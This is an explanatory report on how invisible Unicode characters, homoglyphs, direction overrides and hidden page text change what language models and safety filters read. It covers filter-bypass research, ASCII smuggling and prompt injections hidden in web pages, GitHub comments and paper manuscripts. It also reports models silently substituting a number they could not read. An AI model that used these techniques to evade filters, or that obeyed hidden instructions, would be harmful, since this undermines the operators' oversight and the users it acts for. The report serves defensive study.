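Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same family. But with one invisible character per visible one, Qwen3-14B solved 11.7% of the problems, fewer than Qwen3-8B. The model family also mattered a great deal. Llama-3.1-70B matched the other models on clean text, but with invisible characters it did much worse than a Qwen3 model less than half its size.

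### How the models recover the words

A model reading damaged text must handle both odd token boundaries and wrong or extra characters. Zhuo and colleagues isolated the effect of token boundaries by giving models clean problems with every letter as its own token. Qwen3-30B's score fell only from 94.1% to 91.4%, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 93.6% to 88.3%. Splitting each word at a random point instead lowered both scores by less than one percentage point. Small models were much less tolerant of unusual token boundaries. Single-letter tokens alone lowered Qwen3-0.6B's score from 58.9% to 24.0%.

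Extra characters are a bigger problem, especially if the tokenizer joins them to the real ones. When the researchers inserted a visible A after each character, instead of an invisible character, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell to 3.2%. Oddly, inserting two As did less damage. The tokenizer had been joining the single As to neighboring letters, which produced tokens that belonged to neither the original word nor the inserted As. When the researchers forced every character into its own token, two As no longer did less damage than one.

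Some of the recovery happens in the open. Before solving a problem, a model often writes out a clean version of it. Zhuo and colleagues sorted the answers of Qwen3-30B, with one invisible character per visible one, by whether it had done this:

| What the model wrote first | Share of answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate clean version | 22.4% | 93% |
| A clean version with mistakes | 44.9% | 28% |
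| No clean version | 32.7% | 33% |

These figures alone could just mean that easy problems are easier to rewrite. But when the researchers told the model to remove the noise first, its overall accuracy rose from 43.4% to 66.0%, and a single worked example raised it to 78.8%. Rewriting also helped with moderate shuffling. It didn't help when every word was shuffled, presumably because the model wrote down its misreadings and then relied on them. (Qwen3-30B did the sorting itself, so the categories may contain errors.)

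The rest of the recovery happens inside the network. The model writes *the* as one ordinary token, even after an example that spells words out letter by letter. If it were only skipping the noise and copying the letters, it would write *t*, *h*, *e*, so it must have identified the word before it began to write. In a smaller Qwen3 model, the researchers found some attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to draw on, that concentrated on the visible characters and gave little weight to the noise. For shuffled words, they hypothesize that the model's position encoding keeps nearby letters close together, so that the model can treat them as a set, but they say they have not traced the mechanism in detail.

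Whatever the mechanism is, it weakens as the input gets longer, which a fixed rule for skipping noise would not do. When the researchers put a long irrelevant story before each problem and added invisible characters throughout, accuracy fell from 43.4% to 5.2%. The model's internal representations of the noisy text also drifted further from those of the clean text as the input went on.

### Newer models still lose accuracy

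Light damage to text still lowers the newest models' accuracy. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, changed one character in a tenth of the words in four sets of reasoning questions. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% when they replaced letters with ones from neighboring keys, and to 85.8% when they swapped adjacent letters. Its thinking mode fell further with neighboring-key errors, from 90.5% to 75.8%. Adding words such as *um* lengthened the input but made almost no difference to the open models' accuracy.

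This seems hard to reconcile with DeepSeek solving nine in ten problems in scrambled English. Some of the difference arises because shuffling preserves the letters that wrong keystrokes change. Damaged numbers also account for most of the arithmetic failures that Zhu and colleagues found, because a model can't recover a lost quantity from the rest of the problem. Zhuo and colleagues had left the numerals intact.

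Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses to broken tokens that draw attention away from the useful parts of the question. To test this, they gave four models the attention pattern from the clean question but left the damaged tokens in place, and three of the models got worse. Restoring both the attention and the tokens recovered 45 to 71% of the lost accuracy in three of the four. The model therefore needs the broken tokens to reconstruct the word, even if they are also a distraction. This result and the small loss from cutting up clean text suggest that a large model can handle fragments as long as they spell the right word.

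Another large test found smaller but persistent losses. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made several changes to the text of six multiple-choice tests, such as adding typos and stray spaces. The most harmful change on each test lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points, GPT-5's (with minimal reasoning) by 9.3 and Llama-3.1-8B's by 9.4. So light damage affected GPT-5, a frontier model from a year ago, almost as much as Llama, a small open model.

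### Why the filter falls behind

A large model's advantage over a small one depends on how badly the text is damaged. Mild typos hurt both, perhaps by similar amounts. With typos in every word, neither can read the text, so the target model has little to act on. Some damage between these extremes defeats the small model but not the large one. When every word was shuffled, DeepSeek's thinking mode solved 90.4% of the arithmetic problems and Qwen3-0.6B solved 0.8%.

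If a large model reads damaged text better than the small model that filters for it, a bypass is possible. As the large model gets better at reading such text, a bypass becomes more likely unless the filter improves as fast. Ten years ago, scrambling text to get past a filter would have been useless, because no model behind the filter could have understood it either.

Arithmetic exaggerates the difference, since a filter only has to recognize what a text is about, not solve a problem. A harmless recognition task gives a closer comparison. In *Beyond Clean Text*, Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026) trained models to find words that report events, such as disasters or festivals, in Bangla news. Four were encoders, compact models that label text instead of writing it, with 110 to 550 million parameters. The others were generative language models with one to eight billion parameters.

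Encoders scored higher than generative models on clean text. BanglaBERT Large, an encoder, scored 68.9 on F1, a measure that combines missed events with false alarms, while Llama 3.1 8B, a generative model, scored 57.6. On misspelled text and automatic transcripts of speech, BanglaBERT Large lost 14.6 points on average and Llama lost 2.7. Larger generative models lost less than smaller ones, but larger encoders lost slightly more. The generative models' advantage was clearest when the event word was damaged, and most of the differences disappeared when only the surrounding words were damaged. This is a problem for filters built on encoders, because someone trying to evade a filter will damage the most revealing word first.

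Many filters are encoders of this kind. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) describes open filters built on models with 86 and 184 million parameters. Newer filters are often small generative models. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for example, comes in versions with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. Operators choose small filters because every message has to pass through them, so a slow or expensive filter would add delay or expense to harmless messages too.

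Hackett and colleagues tested commercial and open filters and found that they often classified altered text as harmless when a language model could still understand it. Current models also show this weakness when used as filters. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tests models as moderators of visually altered Chinese text, and larger models mostly kept more of their accuracy than smaller ones from the same developer.

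A filter's score on clean text is a poor guide to how well it handles damaged text. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 open models on sorting users' requests by purpose. Qwen2-7B scored highest on clean text, but typos lowered its score nearly nine times as much as that of Qwen2.5-7B, its successor of the same size. An operator who picks a filter from a leaderboard based on clean text could easily choose the wrong one of these two models.

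Size alone doesn't determine how well a model reads damaged text either. *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear link between size and robustness among small models. In Korean, where a keystroke adds part of a syllable, a typo can turn one syllable into another valid one. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models were no better at handling such typos. Two models of equal size can also misread different inputs because their tokenizers differ. Tao and colleagues compared nine sentence models and found that the damage curves varied by 14.2% under altered characters, but by only 5.6% among models that shared one particular tokenizer. A filter of the same size as its target model may therefore still read damaged text differently.

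### Better filters

The simplest response is to pay for a stronger filter. *ExplainableGuard* (2025) has a large language model point out typos and homoglyphs, explain what looks wrong and write a clean copy of the text, which substantially reduced the success of attacks. A less expensive compromise is to have a second model check the filter's verdicts. In *CorrectGuard* (2026), the best checkers were on average 15.8 percentage points more accurate at judging whether a verdict was right than a rule of always trusting the filter. The gain was 25.8 points for a weak filter and 13.6 for a stronger one, and checkers that needed less computation gained less. The *CorrectGuard* tests did not single out damaged text, but they fit the expected pattern that capable checking helps and costs money.

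Even using the target model as its own filter may leave a gap if the filter has to answer quickly. On the problems with three invisible characters per visible one, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 70.6% when it could think first and 32.8% when it couldn't. An attacker will usually give the target model time to think. Under certain assumptions, filters with much less computing power than the target model also provably miss some inputs.

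A filter could also refuse anything it can't read. Zhu and colleagues found that a check on the tokenizer's output reliably detects broken-up words, although it can't restore them. Flagging damaged text is much easier than understanding it, so even a small filter could do it. But most damaged text comes from hurried typists, people with dyslexia, language learners and bad scans, so refusing all of it would mostly block harmless messages. The filter could instead send only the flagged messages to a larger model, which would cost less than having that model read every message.

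### Using the target model's own reading

A more direct solution is to take the filter's input from the target model. *SoK* (2025), a survey of guardrails, sorts them by whether they act before, during or after the model processes a request. A filter that acts during processing can examine the model's internal activity. If the model has decoded *gadren* as *garden*, that activity should contain some trace of this, so the filter doesn't have to decode the word again.

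This approach leaves only one system reading the text, but it has limits. The filter needs access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually don't have. The traces may also differ from those the filter learned on clean text, since the internal representations drifted apart over long noisy inputs. And the model can decode a request correctly without classifying it as one to refuse, a weakness that also affects refusal training.

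An operator without access to the target model's internals could have the model write a clean version of the request and check that with an ordinary filter. When told to remove the noise, Qwen3-30B attempted a clean version 99.4% of the time, but 17.2% of its answers contained a faulty one, so the filter would sometimes approve text that nobody had sent. The operator would also have to make the target model act only on the approved version. Otherwise, the model could still follow the original request, including anything the rewrite left out.

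### Checking the answer

An output filter avoids much of the problem. A model that receives a question in scrambled English normally answers in ordinary English, so a small filter can read the answer even if the question contained typos, invisible characters or some other trick an attacker invented.

The protection works only when the answer is in ordinary text. If the model answers in an altered form that the user can decode, the filter may be unable to read the answer either. Some answers also mean little without the question. "Yes, the second one" could be harmless or harmful, and a filter that checks the question to find out has to read damaged text again.

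Because agents act as well as write, a filter has to check each action before the agent carries it out. If a damaged instruction in a web page leads an agent to send an email, checking the agent's final report is too late. The action will at least be legible, since an email program needs a proper address. But whether the email should go to that address depends on what the user asked for, so a filter that checks only the email may let it through.

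## How can two texts look the same to a person and differ for a machine?

People can see that a jumbled or misspelled word is wrong, but Unicode allows changes to stored text that don't alter how it looks on screen, or alter it so little that nobody notices.

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, sorted such changes into four families and tried them on the language systems of the time. (The title of their paper contains 1,000 characters that nobody can see.) In each row of this table, a person sees *garden*:

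| Family | What the file stores |
|---|---|
| Invisible characters | g, a, r, a character with no width, d, e, n |
| Homoglyphs | g, Cyrillic а, r, d, e, n |
| Reordering | a control that reverses direction, n, e, d, r, a, g, a control that ends the reversal |
| Deletions | g, a, r, x, a backspace, d, e, n |

Each of these methods uses a feature that Unicode has for a reason, not a fault in software, so banning the characters everywhere would in most cases damage ordinary text.

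### Characters that draw nothing

Software normally breaks lines at the spaces between words. Thai, Khmer and Japanese have no visible spaces between words, so writers can mark the boundaries with a zero-width space. Persian letters join up as in handwriting, but a zero-width non-joiner separates two neighbors that have to stay apart. A zero-width joiner does the opposite. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, a chapter of its standard, also covers variation selectors, which choose a form of the character before them, such as the emoji version of a symbol instead of the plain one.

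Whether a character is invisible depends on the program that displays it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports that 130 of 235 control and format characters had no visible effect in a terminal, a text document and a plain-text table, though some of these may show up in other browsers or editors. The count leaves out the 256 variation selectors, which Unicode puts in a different category. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025), an earlier version of their arithmetic study, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues proposed adding variation selectors to online exams to make chatbots less able to answer questions that students paste in.

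In 2021, many language systems had no vocabulary entry for invisible characters and replaced each one with a general "unknown" token. The extra token interrupts the text, and if it falls inside a word, it also splits the word.

The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, advises that a search or a spell-checker should normally ignore joiners and non-joiners, except in scripts, mainly Indian ones, where these characters can affect the spelling. Not all software followed the advice. When Boucher and colleagues searched Google for "The meaning of life", they got about 990 million results. When they added 250 zero-width joiners to the phrase, they got none.

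*Boosting Big Brother*, a follow-up by Boucher, Pajola and colleagues, showed that such encodings could control the results of particular searches on Google and Bing. The method puts the same hidden encoding in a web page and in the query, as Boucher (2024) explains in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*. Someone who copied the altered phrase from a social media post and searched for it could then find only the pages the attacker had prepared.

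### Letters with doubles

Homoglyphs are a by-product of keeping scripts separate. The Unicode Consortium publishes one list of characters that should share a glyph and another of characters that people are likely to confuse. Even within a single script, in many fonts a small l looks like a capital I, and *rn* looks like *m*.

A reader can also miss a substituted character that looks slightly different from the original. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (Dilworth, 2026) puts a dotless ı in the word *thıs* and reveals the substitution in a footnote. Dilworth wants to use such lookalike characters, called homoglyphs, to protect privacy by confusing programs that identify authors by their style.

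Homoglyphs produce rare or unknown tokens, which can have odd results. In 2021 Google Translate correctly kept *paypal* as a name when translating it into Russian, but when a Cyrillic а replaced a Latin one, it produced *папа* ("father"). Dilworth cites a study of AI-text detectors in which replacing 10% of the characters changed the tokenization 70% of the time.

Scammers used look-alike letters in web addresses long before anyone tried them on language models. In the earliest case that Boucher and colleagues found, from July 2000, someone collected passwords through an address that spelled PayPal with a capital I in place of the final l. Some browsers now show addresses in lower case, which exposes that trick.

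Browsers handle letters from other scripts with Punycode, a standard that rewrites an address using only plain letters, digits and hyphens. Most browsers will show PayPal's address with Cyrillic а's as near-gibberish beginning with *xn--*, which should make a visitor suspicious. But Punycode can also be misleading, because a company's name placed after *xn--* can be a valid code for a few meaningless Chinese characters. Punycode protects only web addresses, and homoglyphs have caused security problems elsewhere, for example in the names on the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

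### Stored in one order, shown in another

Unicode stores text in the order people read it. On the screen, English runs from left to right, while Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left. Numbers and English names inside an Arabic sentence still run from left to right, so a single line can contain both directions. The Unicode Consortium (2025) publishes the rules for laying out such lines and illustrates them with capitals standing for Arabic letters. Text stored as *car is THE CAR in arabic* appears on the screen as *car is RAC EHT in arabic*, which is correct because the capitals are read from right to left.

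The letters usually determine the direction in which text runs. When they don't, writers can use Unicode's invisible direction controls. The strongest, called overrides, force everything after them to run one way. A writer might need one for a part number that mixes English letters, digits and Hebrew letters. The Unicode Consortium advises people to avoid overrides wherever possible because of security concerns.

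A Unicode control character called a directional override can make a reversed string look normal. The machine receives the string in its stored order, along with the control characters. In one example from *Bad Characters*, a person sees "Send money to account 1234", but the file stores the digits as 4321, and a program translating the sentence into French kept that stored number. Someone who followed the French would pay a different account from the one that a person checking the English would approve.

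Scammers had already used overrides to disguise the ending of a file's name, which shows what kind of file it is. In 2021, *Trojan Source*, by Boucher and Anderson, applied the same idea to source code, the text that programmers write. A compiler, the program that turns this text into something a computer can run, reads the characters in their stored order, while a human reviewer reads them in the order shown on the screen. Most compilers accept direction controls inside comments, which are notes for people that the compiler skips.

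The Trojan Source project's website, *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, shows code that appears to check that the user is an administrator before continuing. The compiler treats the check as part of a comment and skips it, so anyone can continue. The method worked in twelve languages, including C, Java, Python and JavaScript. Boucher and Anderson kept it secret for 99 days while software makers prepared defenses. Boucher reports that dozens of compilers, editors and code repositories received fixes. The Rust programming language's team had released its fix by the day of the announcement, according to The Record's *New Trojan Source attack impacts compilers for most programming languages*.

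*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) still lists Trojan Source among the risks for AI coding agents, which often ask a person to approve a command before they run it. This approval is a safeguard, but direction controls in the command could lead the person to approve something other than what the screen shows. A language model that checks the stored characters would at least receive them in the order the computer will follow.

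### Letters typed and then removed

Backspace, delete and carriage return are older than Unicode. Unicode keeps their character codes so that data from older systems survives conversion, and leaves their effects to each application. A display that acts on a backspace removes the character before it. One that acts on a carriage return goes back to the start of the line and writes over what is there, so "Hello" followed by a carriage return and "Goodbye World" appears as "Goodbye World".

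The machine receives the whole word, including the unwanted letter and the control character. Boucher and colleagues considered this family of attacks harder to use than the others. Most systems don't copy deleted text to the clipboard, so an attacker must send the characters straight to the model rather than rely on a victim to copy and paste them. They found that deletion works similarly across platforms, but the standard leaves its handling to applications, so a program that ignores the backspace may show *garxden* and make the change visible.

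### What the 2021 experiments found

Boucher and colleagues tested all four families on five tasks:

- translating English into French or Russian;
- detecting abusive messages;
- deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it;
- finding the names of people, places and organizations;
- identifying the emotion in a sentence.

The researchers tested five open models and three commercial services, from companies including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and IBM. Each sentence received zero to five changes. A search program tried different positions for the changes and kept the versions that did the most damage, judging only by the model's output. The search took about seven minutes per sentence for the open translation model and under a minute for some of the others. The researchers stopped it after ten rounds at most, so a longer search might have done more harm.

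Every system was vulnerable to at least three of the four families. One change was often enough to lower a model's performance significantly, and three made most models useless. Inserting five zero-width spaces cut one model's confidence that "Oh, what a fool I feel!" contradicts "I am beyond proud" from 99.8% to 0.3%. The two abusive-message detectors also became less accurate. Altered sentences designed for Google's translator also worked on Microsoft's, and vice versa, so an attacker could prepare them on one system and use them on another.

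In some tests the researchers tried to force a particular answer. With five changes they succeeded up to 80.0% of the time on pairs of sentences, 90.2% on names and 79.2% on emotions. These figures make the attacks look more effective than they were. The researchers aimed for every possible answer in turn, including the right one, so on pairs of sentences they would have succeeded about a third of the time without changing anything. On names, they counted a success if any part of the output had the label they wanted. But the attacks needed very little information. On pairs of sentences, an attacker who saw only the model's final answer succeeded almost as often (79.6%) as one who also saw its confidence in each answer.

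The changes could also slow a system down. The researchers searched for versions of a sentence that took the translation model as long as possible to process, and could at least double the time. Reordering slowed the model most. Enough such requests at once might make a service unavailable, though the researchers didn't test that.

Invisible characters had no effect on three models: IBM's detector of abusive messages, the model that finds names and the one that identifies emotions. Boucher and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained such characters or, more likely for IBM's detector, that the tokenizers discarded them. The second explanation would also explain why the other three families of attack still worked on these models. A tokenizer that drops every character it treats as invisible restores *garden* if the only change was a zero-width space. If someone typed an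 x and a backspace, it drops the backspace and keeps the x. If someone reversed the letters and added control characters to display them in the right order, it drops the controls and keeps *nedrag*. It also keeps a Cyrillic а, because that letter is visible.

When the researchers rendered the altered sentences and read them with OCR, the translation model recovered from every family except some of the homoglyphs.

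### How newer models cope

The models of 2021 were small by today's standards, and many discarded any character their vocabulary didn't contain. Large models now usually keep such characters and have much more context to work with. The arithmetic tests showed that the best of them can solve most problems even when an invisible character follows every letter.

Small classifiers have changed less. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* tested a detector of machine-written text based on RoBERTa, a model from 2019. The detector caught every unaltered sample, but it missed 13% when look-alikes replaced 5% of the characters, about 14 per text, and 41% when they replaced 20%. Replacing more characters made no further difference.

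A different detector design can avoid most of this. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) describes a detector that shuffles a text and compares how predictable it is to a language model before and after. Homoglyphs made it miss only 0.6% of machine-written texts, and zero-width spaces had similarly little effect. This is probably because the strange characters are present before and after the shuffle, so their effects largely cancel out.

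Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) found that current chatbots can usually undo the swaps. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, they tried to use the swaps to stop students from pasting homework into chatbots. They altered nearly every character in one textbook question about rational and irrational numbers, until even people found it hard to read, but ChatGPT and Gemini still answered it correctly. When they left out the important word *rational*, the models put it back without mentioning it and proved the textbook's theorem.

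The researchers concluded that the models were partly remembering the questions, so they changed part of a question from the textbook's version and used a look-alike character for the change. A well-known puzzle asks whether someone can measure out four gallons with a full 8-gallon jug and empty 5-gallon and 3-gallon jugs. The researchers replaced the 8 with an unusual character that people read as a 6 but the models didn't recognize. Gemini still solved the puzzle for an 8-gallon jug.

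Using more look-alikes could make the trick less effective. In a sum of fractions, the researchers replaced the 1 at the top of each fraction with a character resembling a 7. ChatGPT misread the character as π but could still work out the pattern, because every fraction had the same symbol at the top. When they replaced only one of the 1s, ChatGPT assumed the new character was also a 1 and solved the original problem.

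Alexander and colleagues tried the method on 69 homework questions from a discrete mathematics course and eventually got wrong answers to all of them. They needed 1.54 attempts on average with ChatGPT, and never more than five. With Gemini they needed 1.67 on average, and twelve in one case. An attempt used about three look-alikes on average. Because the researchers kept trying until a model failed, some of the failures may be ordinary mistakes. The smallest number of look-alikes in a successful attempt was zero, which suggests that the models got at least one question wrong without any.

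A model can use context to recover a word hidden by a look-alike character, but it can't recover a number this way. As the jug puzzle shows, it may instead fill in the number it expects, without mentioning that it couldn't read the character. The same mistake could happen with an amount or account number on an invoice.

### An invisible copy of the alphabet

Unicode once had a scheme for marking the language of plain text with a block of invisible characters called Tags, numbered U+E0000 to U+E007F. The block contains a copy of each printable ASCII character (the unaccented letters, digits and punctuation on an English keyboard). For example, the letter a is U+0061 and its invisible copy is U+E0061.

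The designers wanted marks that software could easily tell apart from the text itself. Tag characters could never be part of ordinary writing, so a program that didn't need them could recognize them by a simple rule and ignore them. The scheme proved complicated, and it was unnecessary because web pages and other formatted documents have their own ways of stating the language. The Consortium deprecated it, and *Deprecating Unicode Language Tag Characters* (Whistler, Adams and colleagues, 2010) marked the corresponding internet specification as historic.

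The characters remained in the standard, and the Consortium later gave nearly all of them a new use in emojis. The Welsh flag emoji, for example, is a plain flag followed by invisible letters that spell *gbwls* and an invisible end mark.

Most fonts draw nothing for a tag character on its own, but programs that copy or extract text may keep it. A document can therefore contain a whole English sentence that doesn't appear on the page. Security researchers call this ASCII smuggling, and many have used it to show how someone could hide instructions for an AI assistant.

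A model that receives tag characters may not decode them. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic simple trivia questions, each containing an invisible instruction to reply with a different answer. Some instructions used tag characters and others used a binary code of two zero-width characters. With no help, the models gave the hidden answer at most 1.1% of the time. When they could run code but had no hint that anything was hidden, they gave it 0 to 11% of the time.

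The results changed when the models could run code and had a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) that pointed out the hidden characters. Claude Opus 4 then followed the instructions in tag characters every time. GPT-5.2 almost never followed those but followed about 70% of the instructions in zero-width code, perhaps because the two companies' tokenizers treat the characters differently. Someone who controls only a document can't write the system prompt, so these high figures show what the models could decode, not how often such an attack would succeed. Both companies have since released newer models.

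### A phishing campaign that split the word *funding*

In September 2026 Microsoft described a phishing campaign that used tag characters to hide words from filters. Microsoft's researchers had been looking for instructions hidden from people. They had written a rule to find messages that contained tag characters while developing protection against prompt injection for the company's email security service.

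The first version of the rule flagged any such character and kept raising false alarms, all on messages containing the flag of England, Scotland or Wales. After the researchers exempted these flags, most of the remaining hits came from email security systems, mailbox providers, and researchers who were testing or forwarding examples.

On 9 February 2026 the number of hits jumped to more than 1.3 million. Most of the messages offered business loans or lines of credit and came from about 150 web domains whose names combined a small set of words such as *capital*, *boost* and *funding*. The volume peaked at 2.37 million messages on 26 February. The sender stopped almost completely every weekend and resumed at full volume on weekdays, which is typical of scheduled bulk mail. By late March weekday volume had fallen by about 80%, and it dropped sharply again after 15 May.

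The researchers opened some of the messages and found that the sender had put a single invisible character, the tag version of a space, inside words that filters associate with loan scams. In *funding*, the character sat between *fun* and *ding*. The recipient still saw *funding*, but a filter might not recognize it. These messages contained no hidden instructions.

Spammers have split words with zero-width spaces and similar characters for years. This sender's use of tag characters was new, and Microsoft notes that filters that remove the usual invisible characters might miss them. The sender also delivered the messages through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service that replaces links with its own tracking addresses, so both the sending servers and the links belonged to a company with a good reputation. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its checks give the same result for a message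 with or without invisible characters, and that they flag heavy use of them as suspicious.

The tag-character trick seems to have had little effect on Microsoft's filters. Layers that did not depend on detecting the tag characters flagged more than 99% of the messages. These layers used the reputation of the sender, servers and links, authentication results, signs of brand impersonation, and the output of machine-learning models. Some of Microsoft's filters can also take a picture of a message and read the words with OCR, which avoids the trick.

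The 99% figure applies to one company's filters, and it doesn't show whether the invisible characters helped any of the other messages get through. To find out, Microsoft would have had to compare them with the same messages without the characters. On the busiest day, 1% of the volume would have been almost 24,000 messages. The wider campaign began before the sender adopted tag characters and continued after the sender stopped using them.

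The characters also made the messages easier to find. Ordinary email almost never contains tag characters outside the three flags, so a filter that checks for them can find these messages with few false alarms, even if it can't read the words they split.

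## How is text hidden from people and left for machines to read?

A page's author can write a sentence in plain letters and hide it from people with ordinary layout rules. Programs that extract text mostly ignore those rules, so a language model may receive the hidden sentence along with the rest of the page's text.

### Why extraction keeps what the display hides

A web page's HTML contains its words, and separate style rules set their color, size and position. If the rules make a sentence white on a white background, shrink it to one pixel, place it beyond the edge of the screen or hide the element that contains it, a person viewing the page in a browser won't see it. A program that extracts the page's text usually collects the words from the HTML without applying the styles, so the hidden sentence looks like any other in its output.

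Office files have the same separation. Spreadsheets can hide rows, Word can mark text as hidden, and a PowerPoint text box can sit outside the slide. Li found that markitdown, a widely used text extractor, returned text from nine kinds of places in a PowerPoint file that an audience wouldn't see, including hidden slides and speaker notes.

An extractor could leave out much of this hidden text, because the file records which rows and slides are hidden. Text hidden by color is harder to detect because the program must also check the background, since white letters are invisible on a white page but readable on a blue one. The program has no set rule for leaving out tiny text, because the file format doesn't define what size is too small for people to see.

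### One page, four readers

*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a test with a fake council web page about bin collections. The page gave the annual price as £52 and contained six instructions to AI assistants, one visible and five hidden. One instruction was to say that the service was free.

The table shows who receives each piece of text. The first two columns are based on Saxton's account. Saxton didn't test the last two columns, which follow from how browsers and screen readers normally work.

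| Text on the page | Person | Text extractor | Screenshot reader | Screen-reader user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The price, £52 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A visible note to AI assistants | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| White text on white | no | yes | no | yes |
| An element that a style rule switches off | no | yes | no | no |
| A one-pixel element that screen readers skip | no | yes | no | no |
| The description attached to an image | no | no | no | yes |
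| A comment in the HTML | no | no | no | no |

Saxton asked a home system of AI agents about the bins in three ways, once through an agent that could write files and send email. Each answer gave the right price and listed, as untrusted text, the four instructions that had got through. Saxton then checked for new files, tasks and sent mail, and found none.

The second column would look different for another extractor. Markitdown, for example, returns image descriptions from PowerPoint files. The comment reached none of the four readers, but it would reach a model that receives the raw HTML.

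### Most hidden text is harmless

Text that people can't see is common in ordinary files. Li examined 2,229 documents from public collections and found speaker notes in 71% of the presentations, hidden text in 7% of the Word documents and hidden sheets in 6% of the spreadsheets.

Some hidden text exists for people who can't see the page. Web designers attach descriptions to images and often place labels off-screen for screen readers to speak. A search button that shows only a magnifying glass, for example, may have the word *Search* placed beyond the edge of the screen. A filter that deleted all invisible text would remove these labels for any assistant working for a blind user.

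Programmers also leave hidden notes for their own AI agents. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) examined 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments on GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. GitHub doesn't display HTML comments, but most agents that work there receive the raw text, which includes them. After a first filter for routine software markers, about 3.4% of the items still contained hidden text, but only 2,281 items, or 16 per million, contained hidden text for AI.

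Two thirds of those came from projects coordinating their own agents. In one project, an agent claims a task by posting a hidden comment, then waits eight seconds and rereads the discussion. The task goes to whichever agent claimed it first. Another 43 items were requests for an AI reviewer to write in Japanese. A few projects set traps, such as a request that any automated agent add robot emojis to its title.

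Nakibly and Babo found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted the project's own agents, which often hold passwords or other credentials. In one case from July 2026, a routine-looking bug report contained a hidden request for an agent to expose an access token. The researchers replayed the attacks against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and no model carried out any after the researchers removed the HTML comments. But removing comments would also break the hidden notes that projects use for coordination. Those notes are also risky, because anyone who can comment can imitate them.

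### From keywords to instructions

Website owners were hiding words for machines long before language models. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, recalls that they used white text on a white background to raise a page's position in search results. A search engine that ranks pages by their words counts the hidden words along with the visible ones. A shop selling garden chairs could repeat *hammock* fifty times in white text at the bottom of its page and turn up in searches for hammocks.

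A language model may follow instructions in hidden text, whereas the search engine could only count the words. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, mostly collected in October 2025, for phrases typical of instructions to AI. They added results from two services that scan the internet and confirmed 15,387 instructions, 87% of them invisible to visitors. In the main collection, about eight pages in a million contained one. The true number is higher, because a search for known phrases misses instructions that are worded differently or written in other languages.

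About 70% of the instructions were in places that browsers never display, such as comments and the headers that a server sends before a page. In the visible part of the page, authors most often hid text by matching its color to the background.

About 1,500 instructions were written for promotion, as keyword stuffing had been, to advertise a product, get a good review or have AI systems cite the page. But nearly 8,900 were meant to disrupt the AI system reading them, typically by making it produce random numbers or other nonsense, and about 4,100 forbade the reuse of personal or copyrighted material. Another 3,100 were meant to make AI visitors reveal themselves, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets.

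### Instructions to peer reviewers

In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 such papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post work before peer review. The researchers had hidden the instructions using white text and microscopic type. Ten papers contained only an instruction to give a positive review, three contained only an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The hidden text in the other three set out a whole review, with four outstanding strengths and some trivial weaknesses.

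The instructions could work only if a reviewer gave the paper to an AI system, which many journals forbid. One author therefore defended the text as a trap for lazy reviewers. Lin rejects this defense because a trap only has to reveal that the reviewer used AI, and these instructions also favored the author. Another author admitted the text was inappropriate and planned to withdraw the paper.

Hidden instructions can change an AI system's review of a paper. Lin cites an experiment in which they raised the average score from 5.34 to 7.99, and *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports higher ratings in several AI review systems. But in Lin's tests, the hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

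In July 2025 Lin found no cases in published, peer-reviewed papers. By November 2026 there was at least one, a paper in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* that Taylor & Francis retracted, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026). Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reports that the publisher said phrases such as "immediately write a positive review" breached its policies.

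Nick Brown, a researcher who looks for misconduct in papers, found another example of hidden text inside a figure in a preprint. The text was tiny and the same color as the graph. Brown searched the PDF for the word "Ignore" and zoomed in on the result. A PDF viewer searches the stored text, so a person can use it to see what an extractor would find.

### Traps for copied reviews and homework

Conference organizers have since set the neutral kind of trap that Lin described. In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hid an instruction in every paper it sent out for review, asking AI systems to include two particular phrases in their reviews (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The organizers drew each paper's phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer would almost never use both by chance.

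They found the phrases in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI, and a person checked each one. They then rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers. The method catches only people who give the PDF to an AI system and copy its answer more or less unchanged, so the real number of violations was probably higher.

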